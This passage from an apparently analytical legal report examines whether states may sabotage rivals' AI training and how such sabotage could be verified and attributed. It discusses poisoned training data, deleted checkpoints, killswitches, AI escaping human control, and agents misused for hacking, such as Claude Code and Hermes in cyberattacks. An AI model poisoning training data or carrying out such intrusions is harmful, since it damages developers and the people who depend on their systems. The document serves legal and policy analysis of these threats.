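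The American and Chinese positions make a joint text difficult to draft. The United States regards its chip controls as lawful and separate from sabotage, while China wants any discussion of disruption to include them. A norm limited to covert interference would leave out China's main grievance, but a norm against all disruption would require the United States to give up its most effective lawful means of slowing China down. The dispute is ongoing. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, three days before the two presidents met.

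Drafters would also have to decide how to treat public text. A rule against corrupting another country's training data would cover case 1, but unless it required an intention to impair a model, it might also cover ordinary propaganda that a developer's software happened to collect. If it did require that intention, a state could claim that it had only wanted to persuade human readers.

### The US-China channel

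When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. War on the Rocks (2026) compares the two governments' accounts. The American account refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and sets the next exchange for November. The Chinese account adds that the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control.

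Neither country commits in those passages to refrain from sabotaging the other's AI. The talks grew out of concern about attacks carried out by AI systems, not about sabotage of AI development. According to Stan, who cites Reuters, the United States proposed before the summit that AI labs "police themselves" and share information that would help stop AI-linked cyberattacks from spreading. A White House official denied that a dedicated AI meeting was planned for mid-September, so the agenda was still uncertain.

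The leaders also left "incident" undefined. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether it covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. A sabotaged training run could count as an incident, but neither government has said that it does.

War on the Rocks describes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control, because it has no means of verification or enforcement. Similar measures have been useful before. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline, which Washington used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and which Barack Obama used in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But such measures are easy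 to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

A hotline is better suited to accidents than to covert sabotage. After an accident, the government whose system caused it wants the other side to believe the truth, whereas a saboteur wants to hide it. The victim's government may also be reluctant to call, since it would have to tell its main competitor that an important training run had failed. But a call could still stop a government from retaliating for a failure that had an innocent cause.

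The November meeting, held in Shenzhen on the 19th around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, did not fill these gaps. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Instead the leaders set out different priorities. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough, though by the Chinese account both pledged more cooperation on AI.

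Bessent afterwards described a narrower understanding about weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. A promise not to sabotage AI could become one of these guardrails, but neither president has mentioned such a promise.

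### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

The United States and China have promised restraint in cyberspace before. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". G20 leaders endorsed similar language two months later. The pledge did not cover spying for national security or mention sabotage.

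The American security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that network break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had dropped by about 90 per cent in two years. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, which weakens the case that the pledge caused it and that agreed restraint works.

FireEye and others offered several explanations for the decline. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over units that may have been hacking for private profit. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in embarrassing detail, and in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Shortly before the summit, the United States was preparing sanctions. Some of the remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect, since FireEye could count only the intrusions it found.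 The pledge probably did not start the decline, though it may have reinforced it.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, accused China of going well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men over a hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security. The prosecutors said the campaign had begun before the pledge and continued after it, so some of the theft may never have stopped. China denied the accusations.

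The pledge shows that two rivals can agree on a specific limit without settling their legal dispute. It also suggests that pressure matters more than wording, since China accepted the limit while facing charges, exposure and the threat of sanctions. A promise about AI sabotage would need similar pressure, such as chip sales that one side could suspend.

A rule against sabotage would be easier to apply than the 2015 pledge in one respect. The pledge covered theft only when the motive was commercial, which is hard to prove for AI research because companies and armies can both use it. A ban on sabotage could apply to both commercial and military motives, so the victim would not have to prove which one was behind the attack. But compliance would be much harder to measure. FireEye had hundreds of thefts to count, whereas nobody has publicly documented a state operation to make a rival's AI training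 fail. If the number of known cases stayed at zero after an agreement, that would be little evidence that the agreement was working.

### The Oxford statement on vaccine research

The other precedent concerns research directly. In August 2020, legal scholars convened by the University of Oxford published a statement on protecting vaccine research. They wrote that international law already prohibits states from conducting cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for the research, testing, manufacture or distribution of a Covid-19 vaccine. In their view, this includes operations that damage research data or force a laboratory to make costly repairs or shut down.

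That standard would protect AI developers well. The scholars' statement would clearly cover a laboratory that suffered the losses in case 3, and it might cover a developer forced to shut down a cluster to remove an intruder. It also protects research that has not yet produced anything, which the UN's phrase about services to the public does not cover.

But experts signed the statement, not governments, so it has no more power to create a customary rule than the Tallinn Manual has. A month before they published it, British, American and Canadian agencies had accused a group linked to Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research. In November 2020 Microsoft reported attempts by Russian and North Korean groups against seven companies working on Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. These incidents show that vaccine researchers remained targets at the height of the pandemic, but much of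 the activity was espionage rather than destruction, so it is not evidence that states ignored a ban on sabotage.

The argument for vaccines also relied on a shared interest, because people everywhere needed a vaccine and a state that delayed one would have endangered its own population too. AI research mostly lacks this shared interest, and a rival's frontier model may look more like a threat than a common good. AI safety research is a closer match, because both governments say they want AI to stay under human control and both would suffer if a model escaped it. They might agree to leave each other's safety tests alone before they agreed to protect a whole training programme, although safety testing and training often share staff and computers.

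### How a promise could be verified

A ban on sabotage would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because they cannot confirm that a state has no plan to corrupt a dataset. The tools for sabotage are much the same as those for spying, and no intelligence service would open its networks to a rival to prove that it lacked them. Any verification would therefore have to start with the victim of a suspected breach and trace the breach to its source.

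Developers could prepare for this by computing a digital fingerprint of their data, software and saved weights at regular intervals during a run, and lodging it with a trusted third party. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it changes if anyone alters them. After a suspicious failure, independent experts could compare the files with the earlier fingerprints and establish whether something had changed and roughly when. This would help most in case 3, or if an intruder had edited a dataset in storage. It would not help in case 1, where the data was already corrupt when the developer collected it, or with an employee who weakened the run by making what looked like ordinary research choices.

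The two governments could also agree on how to handle such findings. They could report them through the September channel if both sides defined a failed or altered training run as an incident. Since May 2024, the UN has kept a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, and it tests every six months whether they respond. A panel of experts from countries outside the dispute could examine a developer's evidence in confidence, so the developer would not have to show its research to the state it suspected.

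A narrower promise would be easier to check. Each government could list its largest training sites and promise not to damage or interrupt power, cooling or computation at the sites on the other's list. The developer would notice most violations at once, and investigators would know where to look. But a hostile service would also learn from the list which sites mattered most, and the promise would cover only cases 3 and 4. A saboteur who wanted to avoid detection would be more likely to use the methods in cases 1 and 2, which no inspection regime is likely to catch reliably.

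## Whether self-defence or another legal excuse could cover preventive sabotage

A state that breaks a rule by sabotaging a rival's AI may still have a legal excuse. If the sabotage amounts to force, like the attack in case 4 that destroys chips and blacks out a town, only three excuses are available, which Corn and Jensen list as the target state's consent, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence. For milder sabotage that breaches only sovereignty or non-intervention, a state could also call its operation a countermeasure or plead necessity.

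A government that has not yet been attacked might learn that a rival's leading AI company is about to let AI systems take over its research. It might fear that the result will be a superintelligence, which the rival could use to dominate it or could fail to control. These two fears lead to different legal excuses, because domination would be a deliberate act by a state and a loss of control would be an accident.

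### Self-defence before an attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take those words literally. Many others and a good number of governments think a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, and they usually begin their argument with the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

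Sabotage of a research project would almost never meet that standard. If an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the threatened state has time to deliberate and alternatives to sabotage.

Newer versions of the test depend less on how soon the attack will come. Most of the experts behind Tallinn Manual 2.0 would let a state act in its last window of opportunity, when an opponent has clearly committed itself to an armed attack and further delay would leave the state unable to defend itself. This suits supporters of MAIM much better, because if no defence is possible against a rival that already has superintelligence, the last window closes while the system is still in training.

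A state can claim self-defence before an attack only if its opponent has committed itself to attacking, and a state can build a powerful AI without deciding to attack with it. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice found no rule limiting a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the law on force for concentrating on the start and conduct of wars and neglecting military preparation in peacetime. If he is right, there is a case for new rules about preparation, but the existing rules give a state worried about a rival's AI programme little to rely on.

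Britain weighs several factors when judging whether a state may act in self-defence before an attack. As Attorney General, Jeremy Wright said in a 2017 speech that these include the probability of an attack, its likely scale, and whether the state would have another chance to act effectively with less harm. A government threatened by a rival's superintelligence project might be able to show that an attack would be large and that it would have no later chance to act, but it would find it much harder to show that an attack was probable.

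Even against an imminent attack, a state may do only what its defence requires. The International Court of Justice (1996), in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, confirmed that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the armed attack, whatever means the state uses. Pausing a dangerous AI training run would be easier to defend on this ground than cutting off a town's electricity. If no attack has occurred, however, a government has to judge whether its response is proportionate using a forecast of the attack, usually its own.

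The Court also pointed out that states must report defensive measures to the Security Council immediately. Covert sabotage is hard to reconcile with this duty, because a state can't report its sabotage and stay anonymous, as MAIM allows. In *Nicaragua*, the Court treated a failure to report as possible evidence that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

### Whether a bid for dominance is an armed attack

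The UN Charter's test for self-defence is whether there was an armed attack, and states can do many hostile things without committing one. Hendrycks and Khoja don't use this test when they claim that a bid for dominance "can be considered an act of war". Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to be an actual or imminent armed attack.

They were writing about AI development in general, though, not a project whose leaders meant to disarm their rivals. If the threatened government had intercepted a plan to use the finished system against its nuclear forces, there would be an intended attack, and the last-window argument would be credible. Without such evidence, the government knows only that its rival may soon be able to attack, and most states' militaries can already attack some other state.

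The fear of losing control of an AI gives even less support to a claim of self-defence. An escaped AI might do as much damage as a war, but no state would have decided to attack anyone. A closer comparison is a badly run chemical plant just upstream of a border. The plant may put the neighbouring state in great danger, but the law treats that danger as a matter of prevention and necessity, not as an armed attack.

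Most governments and lawyers reject preventive force, meaning force against a danger that may arise later. *Predictive defense systems and pre-emptive strikes under international law*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, distinguishes this from pre-emptive force, which is used against an imminent attack and has more support. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption", but most of what they describe is preventive by ARROWS's definitions.

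State practice is less clear than the definitions. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Israel's destruction of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 drew little protest. Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the American strikes that followed, divided governments and drew heavy criticism from international lawyers. Even if the strikes on Iran were lawful, they differ from sabotage of an AI programme because Iran had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and no state has made a comparable promise about superintelligence.

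### Countermeasures and the need for a prior wrong

A state can take countermeasures only against a state that has already broken international law, which is why Kurosaki thought Britain could not use them against an intruder in its military AI. A state that merely fears a rival's research faces the same problem, because ordinary AI training breaks no obvious rule of international law.

The rival may have committed some other wrong, such as hacking the threatened state's AI companies. If the two states had a treaty limiting the size of training runs, exceeding the limit would also be a wrong, and the threatened state could respond without proving that the project was about to produce a superintelligence. This is probably the best legal reason for a government worried about superintelligence to want a treaty.

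A government might also argue that a reckless project breaches the duty to prevent serious harm to other states. But under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event happens, which is too late for preventive sabotage. A state can, however, breach a duty to assess risks before any harm occurs. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside a river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risks, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. By analogy, a state might have to assess the risk of losing control before it automates AI research. No court has extended the duty that far, and failing to assess the risk would justify only a modest response.

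Countermeasures may not involve force. The International Court of Justice noted in 1996 that armed reprisals in peacetime "are considered to be unlawful", so even a serious prior wrong could not excuse case 4. Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury the state has suffered. Their purpose is to make the wrongdoer comply, not to punish it, so a state should, as far as possible, choose measures it can undo.

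A state that pauses a training run can let it resume once the rival complies, but there may be nothing to resume if the state destroys every copy of the weights. The intruder in case 3, who deletes saved work, would have a better argument if they had encrypted it instead and offered to hand over the key. The developer would still have lost six weeks, but the Articles do not require every consequence to be reversible.

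Secret poisoning is poorly suited to the purpose of countermeasures, because the government in case 2 doesn't know that it is under pressure to comply. Under the Articles, a state should also call on the wrongdoer to comply, give notice of its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it may act urgently to preserve its rights. Britain does not accept that it must always give notice, and Wright argued in his 2018 speech that notice could expose sensitive capabilities. Even on the British view, the rival would need some way to learn what it was supposed to stop doing.

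The location of the data centre also matters, because a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that committed the prior wrong. If the rival's company trains its model on rented chips in a third country, an intrusion there may breach that country's sovereignty, and the saboteur would need a separate excuse for it.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity is the excuse that best fits sabotage motivated by fear of an accident, because it does not require anyone to have done anything wrong. Under Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the act must be the "only way" for the state to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the target state or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed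 to the danger cannot plead necessity.

In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began spilling oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. This is probably the nearest precedent for destroying foreign property to avert a disaster. But the ship was already a wreck and its oil was already in the sea, whereas a frontier AI project is among its owner's most valuable assets and experts still disagree about whether it will cause any disaster.

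Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts think there is around a 10 per cent chance that future AI will cause human extinction. That danger is grave by any ordinary standard, but it is harder to say whether it is imminent. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), which concerned Hungary's withdrawal from a joint dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's environmental fears too uncertain. A one-in-ten chance of extinction is not certain or inevitable either.

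The legal test may be poorly suited to this kind of risk. A government that had to wait until extinction was certain would act too late, and no sensible regulator would wait until a nuclear reactor accident was certain before stepping in. But a looser test would let any state sabotage any technology that enough of its own experts found alarming.

The only-way condition is at least as difficult to meet, since Hungary lost partly because it had other means of dealing with the problem. A state that fears a rival's AI can try export controls, sanctions, negotiation or the US-China channel on AI incidents, and it has to try them even if they are slower or more expensive. It is also doubtful that sabotage protects the essential interest if the developer can restore a saved copy and carry on. A six-week delay might be enough if the states were about to sign an agreement, but otherwise the danger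 would return.

The Court added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity in any event, because it had helped to bring the situation about. The same rule could weaken a necessity defence for the states most likely to sabotage a superintelligence project. Scher and colleagues describe the companies racing towards superintelligence as caught in a collective action problem, in which developers who worry about the danger continue because others will. A government that has encouraged its own companies to race has arguably helped to create the danger it wants to prevent. The International Law Commission would require the contribution to be substantial, so a small AI industry might not count, but the American and Chinese industries clearly would. States with no frontier AI have the strongest case on this point, but most of them lack the means to sabotage another state's project.

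Even a state that met all these conditions might owe compensation for material losses, because Article 27 leaves that question open. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression. If necessity ever covers preventive sabotage, it will probably cover only a brief interruption of an AI run that is about to cause grave harm, after everything else has failed.

### Consent and the Security Council

An operation does not wrong the target state if that state has validly agreed to it and the operation stays within the terms of the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested joint off-switches for AI projects. Scher and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which American and Chinese officials would install killswitches in large chip clusters, and either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. They also offer the option of building chips that stop working unless several countries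 keep renewing a licence.

Suppose China had agreed to a switch that let American officials permanently disable thousands of Chinese chips, and to the conditions for using it. The United States would be carrying out an agreement if it used the switch under those conditions, even though the physical result could be the same as in a cyberattack. The same shutdown would be sabotage if American intelligence had secretly planted the code. The United States would also lose the benefit of China's consent if it used the agreed switch for some other purpose, such as winning a trade dispute.

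The consent must still be in force when someone needs to use the killswitch. Scher and colleagues propose killswitches partly to stop a country from leaving the agreement and racing ahead. But a state that has lawfully left a treaty normally has no further duties under it. Drafters would therefore need to specify that the consent survives withdrawal, at least for chips installed while the state was a member. Otherwise, using the switch might become unlawful once the state withdrew, which is when the other side would most want to use it.

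If the Security Council decides that a situation threatens the peace, Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows it to order sanctions or authorise force without the target's consent. It could presumably also authorise cyber operations against a superintelligence project. It doesn't need to wait for an armed attack, so it could lawfully address a slowly developing danger, which the law of self-defence covers poorly. But the United States and China each have a veto, and they host most of the projects that anyone would want to stop. The Council is therefore more likely to be useful against a smaller country that tried to build superintelligence after those two countries had agreed not to.

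### Announcing a readiness to attack

MAIM depends on threats as well as attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime in which the threat alone might be enough, because governments would restrain their own AI projects to avoid provoking anyone. The arrangement might still be unlawful even if nobody ever attacked.

Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it. In the 1996 opinion, the Court said that where using force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it is also illegal. One of the Court's examples was a threat meant to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A threat to bomb a country's data centres unless it gives up a line of research comes close to this example.

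The UN Charter's ban on threats of force covers only part of MAIM's escalation ladder. It covers threats to launch missile strikes or to destroy chips through their cooling systems. A state that threatens to spy on a rival, or to degrade its training runs quietly, is not threatening force, though it may be threatening a prohibited intervention. In a 2023 TIME article that MIRI quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted countries to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". If the strike would not be lawful self-defence, a government would violate the Charter just by announcing this policy.

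MIRI observes that the ladder's last step, wider hostilities, moves from stopping the project (denial) to punishment. This step is also the hardest to justify legally, because destroying something unrelated to the project wouldn't stop it and so could hardly be necessary for defence.

A state that threatens to attack because of research has to explain how the research amounts to an armed attack, even though the Court did not prohibit nuclear deterrence. A supporter of MAIM might answer that deterrence also relies on terrible threats. The judges were evenly divided on the hardest part of the case, and with the president's casting vote the Court declined to decide whether nuclear weapons could be lawful when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". Hendrycks and Khoja see superintelligence as a threat of that kind. But the Court was discussing an extreme case of *self-defence*, and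 the nuclear powers defended their policies as a response to aggression.

The threats that Hendrycks and Khoja hope will lead to a treaty could also make that treaty void. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Ordinary diplomatic pressure would not void a treaty, but a country that signed while its rival was threatening missile strikes could later claim that the treaty never bound it.

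### Whether Article XII would be lawful

Article XII of the model treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify attacks on superintelligence projects, even in countries that have not joined the treaty. But states cannot expand a Charter right by agreement among themselves, so the treaty does not strengthen the self-defence argument.

In their later version of the text, Scher and colleagues defend the article partly by precedent, citing Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998. They write that protective action by states is "a reality regardless of precedent". States do take such action, but none of the examples establishes a legal right to it. Nobody has officially admitted to Stuxnet, and the legality of the 2025 strikes is disputed. In 1998 the United States and Britain relied on earlier Security Council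 resolutions, but Russia and China denied that these authorised the bombing.

Article XII is much stronger between members, because each has agreed in advance that the others may act against its projects. There is some precedent for this in the African Union's founding treaty, which allows the Union to intervene in a member state in grave circumstances such as genocide. Such consent would probably be enough to cover cyber sabotage that does not amount to a use of force.

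Whether a treaty can authorise force is more doubtful, because Article 103 of the Charter provides that obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. A 1960 treaty gave Greece, Turkey and Britain a right to "take action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. When Turkey relied on it to invade in 1974, Cyprus replied that no treaty could authorise an invasion that the Charter forbade. A defender of Article XII could argue that a member which has consented to a strike is not a victim of unlawful force. That argument is weaker if the member objects when the strike is about to happen, as it almost certainly would.

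Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty banning superintelligence would create neither obligations nor rights for states outside it without their consent. The ban might eventually bind those states as custom if nearly every state came to accept it as law, although a country that had objected consistently from the start could probably stay exempt. Even then, the ban alone would not imply a right to enforce it by attacking. That right would also have to develop in custom.

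The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets a low limit. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much. Article XII applies only to activities aimed at superintelligence, but the state that wants to act is the first to judge whether an activity has that aim. A state outside the treaty could therefore face sabotage for training a model no larger than one that already existed when the treaty was written, even if it had broken no rule that bound it.

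Former members would be exposed in the same way. Under Article XV, a state that has withdrawn remains subject to protective actions if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues compare this to the sanctions that followed North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, by which time it had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind states whatever treaties they have left, a power that a group of treaty members lacks.

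Article XII also sets a lower standard for attackers than the law of war does, because it makes the protection of civilians subject to mission requirements. Under the law of war, mission requirements don't remove an attacker's duty to weigh the foreseeable harm to civilians and consider less damaging alternatives. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that this duty applies even when a data centre that civilians depend on qualifies as a military objective.

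The members' promise not to retaliate does not bind non-members. If a member blew up a non-member's data centre without a valid claim of self-defence, the non-member could demand reparation and take countermeasures. If the strike were serious enough to be an armed attack, the non-member would itself have the right of self-defence that the members claim for the attacker in Article XII.

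## Proving who sabotaged a training run

Before a government takes countermeasures, it has to know that sabotage occurred and which state was responsible. AI training often goes wrong by itself, so a developer may spend weeks finding out whether it was attacked.

### Showing that there was an attack

Large training runs often break down. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 16,000 chips, and attributed most of them to faulty hardware. A few extra failures caused by an intruder would not stand out. A run can also finish on time but produce a disappointing model because the researchers chose their data badly, or because an idea that worked on a small model did not work on a large one.

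A developer that suspects sabotage needs a clue that ordinary failure doesn't explain, such as a login from an account whose owner was on holiday, or a dataset that differs from the copy the developer approved. Without one, the developer could repeat part of the run on clean data and compare the results. That is expensive, and small differences prove little because even two runs that nobody tampered with seldom produce identical results.

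The search is hardest in cases 1 and 2, where nothing visibly stops working. According to Articles of War, military and legal experts at a workshop warned that sabotage of AI systems could go unnoticed for long periods. Poisoned data is also harder to trace when one model's output feeds other systems, because investigators have to work back through each system to find the source.

Even when sabotage is proven, a foreign state may not be responsible. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research project's training jobs. Investigators in case 2 would have to rule out a similar private grudge before accusing a rival government.

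### From machine to operator to agency

Factual attribution usually starts with logs, which record the addresses that connected to the victim's network, and malware, which often contains the address of the server that controls it. These addresses prove little by themselves, because attackers rent or hijack computers in other countries. The 2015 UN report that set out the voluntary norms says that an operation's apparent origin in a state's territory may be insufficient to attribute it to that state.

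Investigators often depend on a mistake to trace an attack from a machine to a person. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a case in which a hacker's AI agent misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks could read the session logs and see how the hacker sent the agent instructions over Telegram. This evidence was unusually good, but it led to two aliases, "knaithe" and "KnYuan", and not to an employer.

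The last step in attribution, linking the operator to a government agency, is often the weakest. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a Chinese startup with about ten employees that left thousands of screenshots of its work on a public drive. The startup sold hacking software to at least four separate groups. One group's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the Chinese government backs, according to the US Justice Department. An investigator who found the startup's software on a training cluster would know who wrote it, but not which customer used it or on whose behalf. Whether the customer's conduct legally counted as China's would be a separate question.

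AI may make tools even less useful as clues. Investigators once learned a good deal from custom-made malware, but a free tool does not show who used it. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that hackers broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 with a platform built on Hermes and OpenClaw, two AI agent systems that anyone can download. The hacker whom Palo Alto Networks exposed also used Hermes.

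Because the evidence is nearly always incomplete, analysts say how sure they are. American intelligence agencies separate the probability of a conclusion from their confidence in the evidence for it. "Likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, while "high confidence" means the judgement rests on good information from several sources, though it can still be wrong. Companies use the same terms but may define them differently. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese-sponsored group ran the 2025 espionage campaign that misused Claude Code, according to The Blaze's *Unprecedented AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack*.

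Dream, the Israeli company that investigated the Taiwanese intrusion, was more cautious and did not name a group or a state. It found that the operators wrote to each other in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and saw a high probability that they were connected to China. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack without blaming anyone.

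### How much proof is enough

International law sets no standard of proof for a political accusation. A minister may blame another state on evidence that would fail in court, and a mistake mainly damages the accuser's credibility. But under the UN's voluntary norms, states should consider "all relevant information" after an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. The experts who explained the norms in 2021 added the results of any consultations between the states concerned to this list, and repeated that a state should substantiate its accusations.

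International law does not specify how much evidence a state should show when it accuses another of sabotage, or to whom. Britain, France, Germany and the United States all deny that the law requires an accuser to publish its evidence, and no such duty has become settled law. These states have a practical reason to withhold evidence, since publishing it may reveal how an agency watches its rivals. But if a government withholds everything, other states have to trust its accusation without being able to check it.

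Countermeasures carry a greater risk. The International Law Commission warns in its commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility that a state which relies on its own assessment acts at its own risk. A state that disables a rival's servers over sabotage that another state committed, or over what turns out to be a software bug, has itself broken the law. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, was more lenient in 2016, saying that the law doesn't require absolute certainty, only that states act reasonably when they gather information and draw conclusions from it. On the Commission's view, though, a state that makes even a reasonable mistake is still responsible to the state it wrongly punished. A careful government that was only fairly sure who was to blame would therefore keep to lawful steps such as sanctions.

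The standard is highest before the International Court of Justice, where the claimant normally has to prove its facts. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. It has no fixed standard for lesser wrongs, but *Oil Platforms* (2003) suggests how it might treat malware. The United States blamed Iran for a mine that damaged an American warship in the Gulf in 1988, noting that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court found this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Matching code is even weaker evidence, because anyone who obtains a piece of malware can reuse it.

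The International Court of Justice accepts indirect evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area. It concluded from the close watch Albania kept on its coast that Albania must have known about the mines. But it required that such inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt, and it held that control of territory doesn't by itself prove knowledge. A developer's government could use the same reasoning when the evidence is on servers inside the rival state, but it would still need facts from which to infer that the state was involved.

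An intelligence agency may be certain who sabotaged a training run because it has a source inside the rival's service, but it will rarely expose that source to win a case. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the Court could hear a case between them only if both agreed.

### What China and the United States have published

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry alleged that the NSA had stolen data and prepared to sabotage a precision timing system. China's national cyber emergency centre published a technical report that listed 42 hacking tools and compared part of the malware with DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit. The comparison supports the accusation, but less strongly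 than it would have if a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had not leaked DanderSpritz publicly in 2017.

The United States followed in September 2026 with an accusation of copying rather than sabotage. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other developers of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models to train their own. It also describes the proxy services that hid the source of the requests. American developers can check their logs for the same pattern.

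The agencies are much less definite about the Chinese state, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If "likely" has its usual meaning in American intelligence, they see up to a 45 per cent chance that officials did not know. Knowing about the companies' actions is also very different from ordering them. Traffic records, though good evidence of what a company did to a model, are poor evidence of what anyone in Beijing knew about it.

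### The attacks on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which the American agencies later accused, had reported attacks on itself in January 2025, as its chatbot was becoming famous. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* quotes the company's notice that it was temporarily limiting new registrations. Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek didn't answer questions about the source, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek forced to pause new signups following large scale cyberattack* offers only a guess that it was a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a service with traffic. The company did not claim that anyone had interfered with its training.

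XLab, a research laboratory at the Chinese security company Qianxin, traced suspected attacks on DeepSeek back to 3 January and saw the methods change from 20 January, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*. XLab also recorded many attempts to guess passwords. Two botnets (networks of hijacked devices), RapperBot and HailBot, then joined in. XLab believed that the attackers had hired them, because both regularly took orders to attack targets in many countries, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*. In *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*, NSFOCUS, another Chinese security company, inferred that a "professional team" was at work from how quickly the attackers adjusted when DeepSeek moved its service to new addresses.

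Much of the blame fell on the United States. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that the attacking IP addresses were all American, whereas the Global Times wrote in a headline that American addresses were "among thousands". Even if CCTV was right, that would prove little, because attackers anywhere can rent servers in the United States, which hosts a great many of them.

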